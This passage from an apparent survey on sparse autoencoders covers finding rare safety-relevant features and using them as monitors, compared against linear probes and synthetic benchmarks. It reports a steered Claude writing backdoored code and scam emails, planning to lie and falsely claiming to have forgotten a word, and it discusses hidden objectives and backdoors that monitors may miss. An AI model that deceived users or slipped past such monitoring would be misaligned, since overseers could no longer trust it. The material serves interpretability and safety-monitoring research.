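The experiments used values of t of 500 and one billion, at which almost the whole update comes from the token with the largest loss in the batch. That loss may be large because the autoencoder is missing a feature, or just because the token's activation is unusually long or noisy. A rare feature that is also weak will hardly ever cause the largest loss. Tilting also can't help with a feature that isn't in the batch. With 4,096 tokens per batch, a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens appears in about one batch in 244,000. If mixing raises its frequency to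 one in a million, it appears in about one batch in 244. Tilting is therefore best treated as a supplement to better data.

### Collecting data on an unknown danger

The most serious objection is that researchers have to know about a danger before they can collect text about it. They can build a corpus on bioweapons because they already worry about bioweapons. If a model has developed an aim that nobody has thought of, researchers won't know to collect text about it.

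Researchers who enrich the training data may need to know only the general topic, because the SAE can find the specific features. Anthropic's researchers supplied text about bioweapons in general, and the SAE learned separate features for modifying pathogens and dispersing them. A classifier trained on labelled examples would have needed a label for each. Enrichment is therefore useful for exploring known dangers, but it doesn't help find unknown ones.

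A second reply is to cover many topics at once. With 100 special corpora, each making up 0.1% of the training data, 90% would still be web text. A concept that occurs once in ten thousand tokens of one corpus would then occur once in ten million tokens overall, a hundred times more often than if it occurred once in a billion. A long list of topics is more likely than a short one to include something close to an unforeseen danger, but it could still miss it.

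Researchers can also select unusual activations without choosing a topic. Ghosh and colleagues compared random sampling with farthest-point sampling, which repeatedly picks the activation furthest from those already picked. With the same number of tokens, random sampling usually gave better reconstruction, but farthest-point sampling produced latents that were easier to explain in 79% of comparisons. Farthest-point sampling tends to pick activations with large norms, so it probably favours strong features over weak ones. Ghosh and colleagues didn't score rare features separately.

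*Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) takes the opposite approach and trains SAEs for anomaly detection only on safe text. The SAEs have 16,384 latents and learn from about 206,000 activations per model. In principle, such a method can flag a danger that nobody has named, but only as unusual, and harmless inputs can be unusual too. It could also miss a dangerous plan that the model builds entirely out of familiar features.

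### Text about deception and deception by the model

A corpus about the topic is suitable for training an SAE on a subject such as virology. A corpus about deception works only if the model uses the same direction when it produces deceptive text as when it processes descriptions of deception. Otherwise, an SAE trained on a million tokens of spy novels and fraud trials would learn a feature for described deception instead of the model's own, and searching for text similar to a seed would only find more descriptions.

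The steering experiment on Claude's secrecy latent suggests that a latent that represents a concept in text can also affect the model's own behaviour, but this needs checking for each concept. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) studied whether Gemma 2 recognises that a question is answerable. They tested SAE latents for this on several datasets, some of which they built, because the same concept can take a different form in each context. A latent learned from stories about deception should have to pass a similar test on cases where a model deceives someone.

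The alternative is to collect examples of the behaviour itself. *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound* (2026) selects its SAE training data by reward score instead of by topic. It takes 1,000 answers with a reward of at least 2.0 and 1,000 with a reward of at most 0.5, on a scale from −1 to 3, from a public pool of model-written answers. The paper cautions that the reward is only a proxy for good reasoning. Examples of deception are harder to collect this way, because a score that reliably identified deceptive answers would already be the detector researchers want.

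Staged tests avoid some of this circularity. Researchers can instruct a model to lie, or train it to hide something, and record its activations while it does so. The activations should come from text that the model itself wrote. Kissane and colleagues used chat logs with answers from many models, and they think that answers from the model under study might matter for features other than refusal. Even when the model wrote the text, a lie it was instructed to tell may differ internally from one it tells without being told to.

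### Features that get displaced or split

Enrichment can also make an SAE worse at representing other text. The clearest case is the fine-tuned SAEs on Qwen, which lost over a quarter of their explained variance on general text. In safety work, an SAE could gain a latent for nerve agents but lose one for computer viruses. Mixing in 1% of specialized text should do much less damage than training only on specialized text, and freezing the general SAE keeps its latents unchanged.

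A frozen SAE isn't fully protected, however, because the residual SAE's output is added to its own. Koriagin and colleagues found that residual SAEs trained on fewer than 100 million tokens could fire on general text and cut explained variance there by up to 31%. With more than 200 million tokens, the loss was under 1%. That is a lot of text for a narrow danger, and the 25 million special tokens in the mixing example would fall well short, as would the entire medical corpus. Running the residual SAE only on text that a filter needing less compute has marked as relevant could avoid this problem, but any text the filter missed would never reach the residual SAE.

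Splitting is harder to prevent. A narrow corpus contains fewer distinct concepts, so an SAE with many latents has more left over for splitting and absorption. One latent in the medical SAEs responded to "lapse" in words such as "prolapse". In a bioweapons corpus, a dozen latents for particular virus names could fire in place of a general latent for pathogens. Reducing the SAE's width would leave fewer spare latents, but also fewer for the rare concepts in the corpus.

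## Safety-relevant features in real models: finding them and using them as detectors

Templeton and colleagues found latents for many dangerous subjects in Claude 3 Sonnet without adding any special text to the SAEs' training data. Since then, several groups have tested whether latents can detect harmful requests and other concepts, and mostly found that a simple classifier trained directly on the activations does better. SAEs have been more useful for noticing things that researchers hadn't thought to look for.

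### Safety latents in Claude 3 Sonnet

To check whether a latent affected Claude's behaviour, Templeton and colleagues held it at a high value, often five times the highest they had observed, while Claude wrote a response. These are some of the results:

| Latent for | Width of the SAE | Claude's behaviour with the latent turned up |
|---|---|---|
| Security vulnerabilities in code | 1 million | Wrote code with a buffer overflow |
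| Bugs and exceptions | 1 million | Expected correct code to fail |
| Backdoors | 34 million | Wrote a backdoor that opened a network port |
| Sycophantic praise | 1 million | Lavished praise on a user who claimed to have invented a common saying |
| Secrecy | 1 million | Planned to lie to the user |
| Openness and honesty | 1 million | Admitted that it couldn't forget a word |
| Scam emails | 34 million | Wrote a scam email, which it would normally refuse to do |

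The researchers also found latents for manipulation, biding one's time, self-improving AI, biological weapons and hate speech. When they set one hate-speech latent to 20 times its maximum activation, Claude alternated between writing racist abuse and expressing disgust at itself for writing it. They found this unnerving, but they had forced the model to do something it was trained to resist.

The honesty result comes from a small deception experiment in which researchers asked Claude to forget a word. Claude claimed it had, although a language model can't erase part of a conversation it is still reading. Just before this answer, a latent for internal conflicts and dilemmas was active. Turning it up to twice its maximum made Claude reveal the word. A monitor that tracked only latents with "deception" in their descriptions would have missed this one.

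Templeton and colleagues don't think the existence of these features should change anyone's view of how dangerous models are. They also state that their work doesn't show that any of the features are useful for safety. They think the important question is when the features activate.

Most searches started from a danger the researchers already had in mind. They gave Claude a prompt about it and looked at which latents were most active, often removing those that were also active on unrelated prompts. In one more open-ended search, they asked Claude questions about itself and filtered out latents that also responded to a question about the weather. The remaining latents included ones for robots, destructive AI, consciousness, entrapment and ghosts. But a latent for harmful AI might be active only because Claude is explaining that its training made it harmless.

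Templeton and colleagues don't say how often the safety latents fire, but we can estimate it roughly from the width of each SAE. Five of the seven latents in the table come from the smallest SAE, so if the threshold rule holds, their concepts probably occur more than once in a million tokens. A concept that had a latent only in the largest SAE could be as rare as one token in 12 million. The list is therefore evidence that SAEs can find dangerous concepts that are fairly common in text, but not that they can find very rare ones.

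### Safe-SAIL: which settings give the most safety latents

In *Safe-SAIL*, Weng, Zheng and colleagues (2025) treated safety as a rare subject in text and asked which SAE settings produce the most latents for it. They studied the chat model Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, using TopK SAEs with 20,480 latents.

Explaining every latent in every SAE would have cost too much, so they first built a quicker test from 10,000 pairs of queries. A language model rewrote each risky query to remove the risky concept and leave everything else as it was. For example, a description of a shooting game kept its plot, but the "terrorist organizations" became "enemy forces". For each latent, Weng and colleagues then calculated the share of pairs in which it fired on the original query but not on the rewritten one:

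contrast rate = (pairs where it fires only on the original) / (all pairs)

The contrast rate, which they call a frequency, is different from a firing frequency. A latent could have a contrast rate of 0.5 on these pairs and still fire on only one token in a million of ordinary text.

To count safety latents, they kept those with precision above 0.75 and recall above 0.2 on a set of over 70 risk categories. The low recall threshold includes latents for narrow concepts, which fire on only part of a category. A language model wrote an explanation for each remaining latent, and a model used that explanation to predict which parts of a text would activate the latent. The explanation score is the correlation between these predictions and the latent's actual activations.

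They compared SAEs at layer 17, about halfway through the model. Most were trained on the output of the layer's MLP, the part that processes each token separately. One was trained on the residual stream, the running total that each layer adds to.

| Activations | Active latents (k) | Reconstruction error | Latents with a contrast rate above 0.25 | Safety latents | Explanation score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
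| MLP output | 20 | 0.0346 | 130 | 366 | 0.37 |
| MLP output | 200 | 0.0191 | 406 | 1,160 | 0.29 |
| MLP output | 500 | 0.0125 | 215 | 775 | 0.31 |
| MLP output | 1,000 | 0.0061 | 25 | 264 | 0.38 |
| MLP output | 2,000 | 0.0004 | 3 | 0 | – |
| Residual stream | 200 | 0.0858 | 120 | 505 | 0.34 |

The SAE with 200 active latents on the MLP output had the most safety latents, and they covered pornography in the finest detail. Increasing the number of active latents to 2,000 cut the reconstruction error by a factor of almost 50 but left no safety latents, so the SAE with the best reconstruction was the least useful for finding dangerous concepts.

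Weng and colleagues attribute this to safety concepts taking up only a small part of the space. When few latents can be active, the latents cluster around a handful of main directions. Allowing more to be active spreads the latents out, and at first more of them represent safety concepts. Eventually they spread so evenly over the whole space that few fall in the small part that safety concepts occupy.

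They support this with a toy model in which an SAE with 40 latents reconstructs 20-dimensional vectors. They imitate rarity by multiplying the loss on safety examples by 0.1. The number of latents that separate safety examples from others does peak at an intermediate k. However, the toy model has only one safety direction, which a good SAE could cover with one or two latents. Extra latents are a sign that the SAE has split that direction rather than found more features, and the same may be true of some of the 1,160 latents in the real SAE.

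The drop in safety latents at high k may also have a simpler cause. With 2,000 active latents out of 20,480, about a tenth of the latents fire on any given token. Over a query of 30 tokens, a latent that fired at random would fire at least once about 95% of the time. A latent that fires somewhere in nearly every query can't pass the precision test, however strongly it responds to terrorism. Ignoring weak activations in the test might recover some of the missing safety latents. Random firing wouldn't explain why 20 active latents gave fewer safety latents than 200, since it is rarer with 20.

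The quick test tracks the final count, but partly because both depend on whether a latent fires on risky queries and not on their rewritten versions.

Rarity in the SAEs' training data probably had little effect on these results. Weng and colleagues trained the SAEs on queries and responses about politics, pornography, violence and terrorism, the same four subjects for which they counted latents. They don't report how often any particular concept appeared, but together these subjects must have been far more common than in web text. Their 1,758 explained safety latents, from five layers of the model, are therefore weak evidence of what an SAE trained on ordinary text would find. They also don't cover deceptive alignment or self-replication, which the paper leaves for future work.

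### How reliable are these latents?

Weng and colleagues also asked the model about 20 pornographic websites and recorded the activations of three latents as it processed the addresses. One latent seemed to respond to the type of site, and the other two to the form of the address. All three barely activated on onlyfans.com, even though the model confidently identified it as an adult site, so a monitor built on them would have missed it.

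Some of the latents clearly affect behaviour. Turning up one for profanity raised the rate of unsafe responses to abusive queries from 0% to 97.8% in English and 95.2% in Chinese. At a somewhat lower strength, turning up the same latent produced more unsafe responses than a system prompt did, with less damage to the model's general ability. Turning up a latent for pornography raised unsafe responses from 22% to 74%, but the model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, dropped from 49.8% to 27.9%. Guessing would score 25%, so the intervention at that strength also badly damaged the model's general knowledge.

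As with Claude's secrecy latent, however, these steering results don't show that the latents would work as monitors.

### Harmful intent in Gemma 2

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) tested whether they could tell from the activations of Gemma 2 9B if a user was asking for help with something harmful.

The harmful training examples came from HarmBench, a collection of dangerous requests, and the harmless ones from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions. The researchers modified some of the harmful requests by adding jailbreaks, which are text designed to get a model to comply with a request it would normally refuse. They also made some harmful-looking requests harmless, for example by asking only how many words the text contained. In the hardest test, the collections of requests, the jailbreaks and the ways of making a request harmless all differed from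 those used in training.

They measured the AUC, the chance that a classifier gives a random harmful request a higher score than a random harmless one. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

An ordinary linear probe scored 1.0 on the training examples and about 0.999 on the hardest test. Single latents from the existing Gemma Scope SAEs did much worse and couldn't fit the training examples. Classifiers that combined about 20 latents could fit them, but did worse than the linear probe on the new jailbreaks. Smith and colleagues had expected the opposite, because they thought a few meaningful latents would be less likely than a full probe to pick up accidental patterns in the training examples.

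The original SAEs were trained on web text formatted as user prompts, without model replies. To test the SAEs more fairly, Smith and colleagues fine-tuned them on real chat data that included replies, as Kissane and colleagues' refusal results would suggest. This closed only about half of the gap between the best single latent and the linear probe. Training new SAEs entirely on chat data worked no better than fine-tuning.

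If harmful requests were too rare in the SAE's data, adding more of them should have helped. The researchers added the probes' training prompts to the fine-tuning data, repeating them several times in some runs. They also reset some of the latents to random values, in case the existing ones could no longer change enough to learn anything new. Neither change made a significant difference, though the results were noisy enough to hide a small benefit. The researchers don't report how common harmful requests were in the chat data. Still, this is the closest any of the detection studies comes to testing rarity, and it suggests that rarity wasn't the main problem.

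Part of the problem was that the SAE's reconstruction lost information the probe needed. When the researchers trained a linear probe on the reconstruction instead of the original activation, the AUC hardly changed on the training examples but fell by 0.048 on the hardest test. On that test, a probe on the original activations would rank about 1,000 of every million harmless requests above an average harmful one, compared with nearly 50,000 for a probe on the reconstruction. Fine-tuning on chat data reduced the drop in AUC only slightly, to 0.039.

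The poor scores of single latents are harder to interpret. Gemma may have a feature for harmful intent that the SAE learned badly or not at all. Or the model may not represent harmful intent as a single feature. A linear probe could still detect it by adding up many weak signals, such as violence, urgency and the typical wording of jailbreaks, but even a perfect SAE would have no latent for it. Smith and colleagues think several of these causes probably contribute.

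### Few examples and unbalanced examples

A linear probe needs labelled examples, which may be scarce for a rare danger. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested whether SAEs have an advantage when there are few examples. They collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as recognising a basketball player's name or a front-page headline. For each task, they chose the latents whose average values differed most between the two classes and trained a classifier on up to 128 of them.

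Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether adding SAE classifiers to a set of five ordinary methods improved results. For each task, they chose the best method on validation data, with and without the SAE classifiers among the options, and compared the two choices on separate test data. Comparing many SAEs and reporting only the best would have favoured the SAEs, since some would win by luck.

With plenty of balanced examples, the imagined user chose an SAE classifier for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average score got slightly worse. The researchers then varied the number of training examples from 2 to 1,024 and the share of positive examples from 5% to 95%. SAEs gave no meaningful improvement on average anywhere in either range. They didn't help with randomly mislabelled data either.

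The researchers varied how many examples the classifier saw but kept the SAEs and their training data the same. These results therefore don't test the kind of rarity that limits SAEs, which is how seldom a concept appears in their training data. The researchers don't report that frequency for the concepts they tested. Many of the tasks involve common subjects, and widening the SAE from 16,000 to 1 million latents made little difference. If the main problem had been that the concepts were too rare to have latents, the widest SAEs should have done noticeably better. The unbalanced tests also stop at 5%, which is 50,000 times as common as one in a million and far from the rarity that matters for safety.

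SAE classifiers often did worse than a linear probe in tests with changed languages, altered names and other shifts. At least one of the failures came from an imprecise latent rather than a missing one. A latent for living rooms scored 0.99 at recognising the phrase "living room" in English sentences, but 0.64 on French translations because it didn't fire on the French phrase.

In *Safe-SAIL*, a model failed to refuse a request in Hindi for child abuse material, and the latents for sexual exploitation activated weakly or not at all. Weng and colleagues conclude that the model doesn't understand these concepts in Hindi. The failure to refuse is consistent with that, but inactive latents alone would be weak evidence, since an SAE can learn a latent that works in only one language.

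Newer SAE designs may be slightly better for classification. Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight designs, from the original ReLU SAE to Matryoshka, and saw a small improvement with newer designs that wasn't statistically significant.

### When the baseline is too weak

In an earlier study, *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, Bricken, Marcus and colleagues (2024) found that SAE classifiers slightly outperformed ordinary probes at recognising harmful prompts about bioweapons. Some of the SAEs were trained on extra biology text. Anthropic presents this work as preliminary.

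The SAE classifiers took each latent's highest value anywhere in the prompt, so they could catch a dangerous phrase in the middle. The ordinary probes took the highest value of each activation dimension in the same way. But a single dimension usually has no meaning of its own, and Kantamneni and colleagues found that this method works badly for ordinary probes. They built a better probe that learns which tokens to weight most heavily. SAE classifiers beat probes that read only the last token on 19.6% of tasks, but won on only 8.7% once the stronger probe was available.

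*Takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, a forum post about the same study, reports that promising results for SAEs repeatedly disappeared when the researchers put more effort into the baselines.

Smith and colleagues mention that Apollo Research found linear probes better than SAE classifiers at detecting a model's deceptive behaviour. Kantamneni and colleagues cite an experiment on removing bioweapons knowledge from a model, in which changing the relevant SAE latents worked less well than simpler methods.

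For a known danger, a linear probe is usually the better choice. Because it doesn't use an SAE, it also avoids the frequency problem in the SAE's training data. Researchers who can write or collect a few thousand examples of a rare concept can train a probe on them, though they still have to make sure the examples resemble real cases.

### Finding things that nobody had labelled

Training a linear probe requires knowing what to label. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* that this explains the mixed record of SAEs. SAEs did badly when researchers named a concept in advance and tested whether a method could detect it or steer toward it, but succeeded when researchers were trying to discover the concept itself.

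One proposed reason SAEs lose to probes at detection is that an SAE computes its latents from the activation, so they can't contain any information that isn't already available to a probe on that activation. But when researchers don't know what they are looking for, an SAE gives them thousands of readable latents to search.

One method they describe starts with a large set of texts and an outcome for each, such as news headlines and the number of clicks they received. Researchers train an SAE on vectors representing the texts, pick out the latents that best predict the outcome, and have a language model explain them. The explanations become hypotheses, for example that headlines about a certain subject get more clicks. This method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than using topic models or asking a language model directly.

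A similar method, applied to the human ratings used to train chatbots, showed that raters often preferred toxic responses and tended to rate responses lower when they emphasised environmental sustainability. This finding is useful for safety because a chatbot trained on such ratings could learn the same preferences.

A latent used in this way doesn't have to be very accurate. Once researchers have used it to form a hypothesis, they can label the texts themselves to test it. That test can still succeed if the latent misses half of the relevant headlines, but a monitor that relied on the same latent would miss half of the dangerous messages.

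Smith and colleagues also had their clearest success when using SAEs for discovery. An early version of their harmful-intent data contained a flaw that they noticed only because one of the SAE latents that best separated the two classes seemed to respond to question marks. Only the harmless examples included questions, so a classifier could do well without recognising harm. They fixed the flaw before the main comparison, so the linear probe, which outperformed the SAE, also benefited from the correction.

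Ordinary probes can find such flaws too. Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent for full stops that distinguished human text from ChatGPT text with an AUC of 0.82, because the ChatGPT examples more often ended in a full stop. They then ran an ordinary probe over 2.8 million tokens of general text. It was most active on punctuation, which revealed the same flaw. In another dataset, a latent for ungrammatical sentences led them to many that people had wrongly labelled as grammatical, and an ordinary probe found them too. Both methods started from labelled data, so these results don't show that a probe could replace an SAE when there are no labels.

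Auditing a model for a hidden objective, as Marks and colleagues did in 2025, is closer to what safety researchers need, because they don't know in advance what the objective is. Smith and colleagues are otherwise pessimistic about SAEs and have made SAE research a lower priority, but they single out exploring mysterious behaviour in models as a promising use. However, an audit could easily miss an objective that, like a backdoor with a rare trigger, hardly ever affects the activations in the SAE's training data.

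Peng, Movva and colleagues don't report how often the discovered concepts occurred, but most were probably common, and some, such as question marks and full stops, certainly are. The hypothesis method also favours common concepts in two ways, because a concept must have a latent and then occur often enough to predict the outcome. In a set of 100,000 responses, a concept found in one response in a million would most likely not occur. Some of the latents they list from a general SAE-like dictionary are more specific, including one for meningitis symptoms and one for the dangers of mixing bleach and ammonia. So discovery can go beyond broad themes, but nobody has measured how rare a concept can be before discovery fails.

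Checking hypotheses afterwards can reveal that a latent's description is wrong, but it can't uncover a rare feature that has no latent, because there is no hypothesis to check. The same is true of a model's hidden behaviour, and researchers would also have no examples of that behaviour to train a probe on.

The way researchers score SAEs could also hide problems with the rare latents that do exist. Smith and colleagues recommend weighting each latent's interpretability score by how often it fires, because an uninterpretable latent that fires often makes a typical prompt harder to understand than a rare latent does. This weighting is reasonable for understanding everyday text, but very rare latents would count for almost nothing, so an SAE could get an excellent score even if its latents for rare dangers were unreadable.

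## What synthetic experiments can and cannot say about real models

Researchers can score an SAE on every true feature only if they made the data themselves. To apply the results to a language model, they must assume that the artificial data resemble the model's activations in the ways that matter. This is a big assumption for rare features, because almost all the "rare" features in these experiments would be common in a language model.

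### How often the rarest features fired

The table compares the main synthetic experiments with a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens. The last row assumes 8 billion training tokens, the number used for some Gemma Scope SAEs. The other frequencies and counts follow from each experiment's settings.

| Experiment | True features | Tail exponent s | Frequency of the rarest feature | Training samples containing it | Recovery measure |
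|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues, ten clusters | 800 | 1.0 | 1 in 290 | 340 | MCC on directions, latents per cluster |
| The same, steepest tail | 800 | 2.0 | 1 in 1,550 | 65 | The same |
| The same researchers, 50,000 clusters | 400,000 | 1.05, then 30 | 1 in 360 million | 0.0003 | Agreement between seeds |
| Choi and colleagues, easiest setting | 3,072 | 0 | 1 in 51 | 20,000 | MCC on directions and on coefficients |
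| The same, hardest setting | 12,288 | 1.0 | 1 in 2,000 | 490 | The same |
| Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, SynthSAEBench | 16,384 | 0.5, rescaled | 1 in 2,000 | 100,000 | MCC on directions, F1 |
| Once-in-a-billion concept in a language model | Unknown | Unknown | 1 in 1 billion | 8 | None |

The counts leave out repeated passes over the same data. Choi and colleagues made five passes, so the rarest feature in their hardest setting fired about 2,440 times in total. Song and colleagues' settings imply about 820 passes over 100,000 samples. Repetition gives the SAE more training steps but no new combinations of features.

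Only the dataset with 50,000 clusters has features nearly as rare as one in a billion, and the rarest of them almost certainly never appeared in the SAEs' training data. Among the experiments that tested which features the SAEs recovered, Korznikov and colleagues' included the rarest features, some appearing in only one sample in 316,000.

The rarest features in SynthSAEBench and in Choi and colleagues' hardest setting are about equally frequent, but SynthSAEBench has 200 times as many examples of them. A rare feature can be hard to learn because it adds little to the average loss, or because the SAE sees too few examples of it. SynthSAEBench tests a mild version of the first problem and hardly tests the second. A feature would have to occur once in every 25 million samples to have only 8 examples in the benchmark's 200 million.

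Whether 8 examples are enough depends on how well the SAE reconstructs everything else in those activations. Suppose someone marked the n samples that contain a rare feature and averaged them. If the feature has strength a, and the rest of each activation has length r and a new random direction every time, the average has a cosine similarity with the feature of about

a / √(a² + r²/n)

In SynthSAEBench, the rarest features have a strength of about 4 and the activations have an average length of 28. The similarity is almost exactly 1 with 100,000 samples, 0.95 with 490, and 0.37 with 8. But if an SAE had already accounted for 95% of the squared length of the rest of the activation, 8 samples would give a similarity of 0.87.

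So 8 examples could be enough in principle, but this calculation is optimistic because an SAE is trained without labels showing which samples contain the concept. In text, a rare concept also tends to appear several times in one document and alongside the same related concepts, so the rest of the activation would not average out as random directions do.

### The tail may be steeper in real models

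SynthSAEBench, the sixteen settings and the experiments of Song and colleagues cannot test for the pathological regime, in which common features take up most of the latents. In the allocation model of Michaud and colleagues, this can happen only if the exponent s is above 1, and s is 1 or less in SynthSAEBench and the sixteen settings. Song and colleagues used larger exponents, but only for the frequencies of whole clusters, and the features within a cluster were equally common. In all three studies, every feature is also a single direction, so there are no curves or surfaces for the latents to tile.

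The exponent s also changes how much an SAE can lower its loss by learning rare features. With 12,288 features and a pure power law, the rarest three quarters of the features account for half of all firings when s is 0.5, 14% when s is 1, and only 0.7% when s is 1.5. If real features have an s well above 1, an SAE can leave most of them unlearned with very little increase in loss, and the benchmarks make rare features look easier to learn than they are.

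### The lower-bound argument

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso call SynthSAEBench a lower-bound test. Their argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The benchmark's activations are sums of a few fixed directions, which is exactly the situation researchers designed SAEs for.
2. The activations of a real language model are at least as hard to decompose.
3. Therefore, an SAE design that fails on the benchmark has little hope on a real model.

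The first premise is true by construction, but the correct features may not give the lowest loss. In the standard test, with 4,096 latents for 16,384 features, an SAE can lower its error by mixing correlated features, so even a perfectly trained SAE might score poorly. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso accept this and say the goal is to find designs that recover features cleanly even with too few latents.

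Peng and colleagues prove that narrow SAEs recover the most common features if the SAE's loss is close to the lowest possible, k is right, and each feature sometimes occurs without any given other one. These SAEs can still mix features slightly, because the theorem counts a feature as recovered when a latent's direction is close enough to it. The theorem also allows each latent its own cutoff for detection, while SynthSAEBench counts any positive value as a firing. An SAE could therefore meet the theorem's definition of recovery and still have a mediocre F1 on the benchmark.

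### Are real activations at least as hard?

The second premise is much less certain. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso write that they don't know how to set the number of features, the strength of the correlations, the depth of the hierarchy or the amount of superposition, because nobody knows these values for a language model. They did match the average length of the activations to that of a layer of Pythia-160M.

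By their own calculation, the benchmark's features overlap more than those of a large model would. If N features point in random directions in D dimensions, a feature's similarity with its closest neighbour is about

√(2 ln N / D)

The paper prints this formula without the 2, but its figures fit only if the 2 is included. SynthSAEBench has a similarity of about 0.15. A model with 6,000 dimensions would have only 0.1 even with ten trillion features, so the benchmark is harder in this respect than a modern language model.

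However, interference comes from all the features active at the same time, not only the closest neighbour. If those features are equally strong, the noise on a latent is proportional to the square root of k/D, where k is the number of active features and D is the number of dimensions. SynthSAEBench has 34 active features in 768 dimensions. A model with 2,000 dimensions, roughly the width of Gemma 2 2B, would have the same noise with about 90 active features. That is plausible, given that almost 300 latents were active on an average token in the largest SAE on Claude 3 Sonnet. The benchmark may therefore not be harder than real models.

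The benchmark's random directions are also unrealistic because they don't depend on which features occur together. In a trained network, overlapping features may mostly be ones that seldom occur together, which would reduce interference.

Grouping features into clusters can make them easier to learn consistently. In one experiment, Song and colleagues divided 800 equally common features into clusters and drew each sample from a single cluster. When they increased the number of clusters from one to 100, agreement between seeds rose from 0.62 to 0.67, although the match with the true features stayed at about 0.74. The effect is small, but it shows that added structure doesn't always make the problem harder.

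By the threshold rule measured on Claude 3 Sonnet, an SAE with 16,384 latents should easily find even the rarest features in SynthSAEBench, whose frequency is about eight times the threshold. But in Vafaii and colleagues' test, a ReLU SAE with an L1 penalty, the design Templeton and colleagues used on Claude, had an F1 of only 0.52 on the rarest quarter of the features.

Features may seem harder to recover on the benchmark than in Claude partly because the test on Claude was much more lenient. A latent could pass it while missing most mentions of its concept. Counting names also underestimates how often a feature fires. If the true frequencies were eight times the counts, the rarest features on the benchmark would be at the threshold, where about half of them should have a latent.

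Experiments by Choi and colleagues also suggest that the hardest synthetic settings may not resemble real models. In their settings with s = 1, the Matching Pursuit SAE recovered directions little better than chance, with an MCC of about 0.2. On two language models and two image models, the same design had the highest agreement between seeds on directions among the six existing designs they tested. Its agreement averaged 0.82, compared with 0.73 for TopK.

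An agreement of 0.82 doesn't show that the latents recovered the true features, and the figure is probably too high because about a quarter of the Matching Pursuit latents were dead or near-duplicates. Their activation values also agreed much less, at 0.49. Still, whatever makes this design fail in the synthetic settings doesn't seem to affect real activations in the same way. Choi and colleagues say it is unclear which of their settings is the most realistic.

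So the second premise doesn't hold in general. Real activations may be easier than synthetic ones because of how the model arranges its features, or because some rare features are very strong. They are almost certainly harder in that their rarest features are rarer. A design that can't learn a feature from 100,000 examples is unlikely to learn an equally strong one from 8, but the benchmark doesn't rule out that some real features would be easier to learn.

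SynthSAEBench shows that SAEs can fail to recover features even when activations are sparse sums of directions. Their failures on language models are therefore not enough to show that the features aren't linear, though people often explain them that way. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso go further and place the bottleneck in the SAEs rather than in the linear representation hypothesis. That doesn't follow for language models, where both could be at fault.

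### Five matches with real models

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso reply to doubts about realism by pointing out that the benchmark reproduces five things researchers had already seen in SAEs on language models:

- Matryoshka SAEs are good at identifying concepts despite poor reconstruction.
- Matching Pursuit SAEs reconstruct well but are poor at identifying concepts.
- Linear probes identify concepts better than SAE latents do.
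- A higher L0 increases recall and lowers precision.
- BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs perform about equally well.

This is evidence that the benchmark resembles language models in some ways. The researchers also varied the correlations, the strengths and the depth of the hierarchy, and Matryoshka SAEs usually remained the best at recovering features while Matching Pursuit remained the best at reconstruction. The first two matches therefore don't seem to depend much on the researchers' guesses about those settings.

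The last match is less impressive because Vafaii and colleagues had adjusted the JumpReLU SAE's settings to work better on the synthetic data. The two designs also performed differently with 16,384 latents, where BatchTopK had an F1 of 0.45 and JumpReLU had an F1 of 0.33.

All five matches concern averages over latents or over common concepts, not rare features, so a benchmark could reproduce them even if its tail of rare features were completely unrealistic. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also tested lower firing frequencies for all the features, for example by halving them, and the designs ranked broadly as before. But this doesn't change how rare the rarest feature is compared with the others, and the scores were still averages over 4,096 latents.

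One match between synthetic and real results does involve frequency. Song and colleagues found that latents that fired more often were more consistent between seeds, both on synthetic data and in Pythia-160M. This is a fairly weak test, since almost any theory of SAEs would predict that latents with more examples are more consistent.

A stricter test would be to reproduce the threshold that Templeton and colleagues measured on Claude. Researchers could train SAEs of several widths on data with s = 1 and far more features than latents, and check whether the frequency at which half of the features have a latent falls as 1/N. The SynthSAEBench software can already generate data with a million features at about 7,000 samples per second on one Nvidia H100, so a hundred million samples would take about four hours. With 34 features active at a time, the rarest feature would occur in about one sample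 in 420,000, or roughly 240 times in all. If the threshold behaved as it did on Claude, we would have much better reason to trust the benchmark on rare features.

### From synthetic success to real success

Some methods do very well on synthetic data. The ConSDL method of Choi and colleagues had an MCC of at least 0.92 on directions in all sixteen settings, and BeFOND had an F1 of 0.95 on the rarest quarter of SynthSAEBench's features. These results do not show that the methods would also find the rare features of a language model.

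In their synthetic tests, Choi and colleagues knew how many latents to use and gave every SAE exactly one per feature, as did Vafaii and colleagues. Nobody can do this for a language model, because the number of features is unknown and probably far larger than the number of latents in any SAE. The best synthetic results therefore depend on a condition that researchers may never be able to reproduce with real models.

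The researchers also knew how many features were active in their synthetic data. Choi and colleagues tried k values of 60, 90 and 120 on data with an average of about 60 active features. In a small test with 40 features, Song and colleagues found that recovery was best when k equalled the true number of active features, and that setting k too low hurt recovery more than setting it too high. For a real model, they recommend choosing the k that gives the highest agreement between seeds, and erring on the high side. Their test had only 8 dimensions and 8 active features, so it was much simpler than a language model.

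Successful recovery in synthetic experiments may also depend on simplifications in the data. ConSDL's average agreement between seeds on Pythia-160M was 0.85, lower than its recovery of the true directions in any synthetic setting. Choi and colleagues suggest that real activations may contain more concepts than synthetic data, have more uneven frequencies, or not be sparse sums of directions at all. Any of these could affect rare features more than common ones. For example, if an SAE reconstructs a common curved feature imperfectly, the remaining error could easily exceed a rare feature's entire contribution.

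Chanin and Garriga-Alonso consider the most important limitation of their benchmark to be "unknown unknowns", properties of real networks that nobody has thought to include in the data. A method with many adjustable settings can do well on a benchmark by relying on the absence of such properties. BeFOND may have benefited in this way from the limited variation in feature strengths.

A language model may represent the rarest concepts weakly or not at all. A synthetic generator, however, adds every feature to the activations at its full strength, even if that feature occurs only once in the dataset. A perfect score on synthetic data therefore can't show how strongly, if at all, a language model represents a rare concept.

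### What synthetic data can establish
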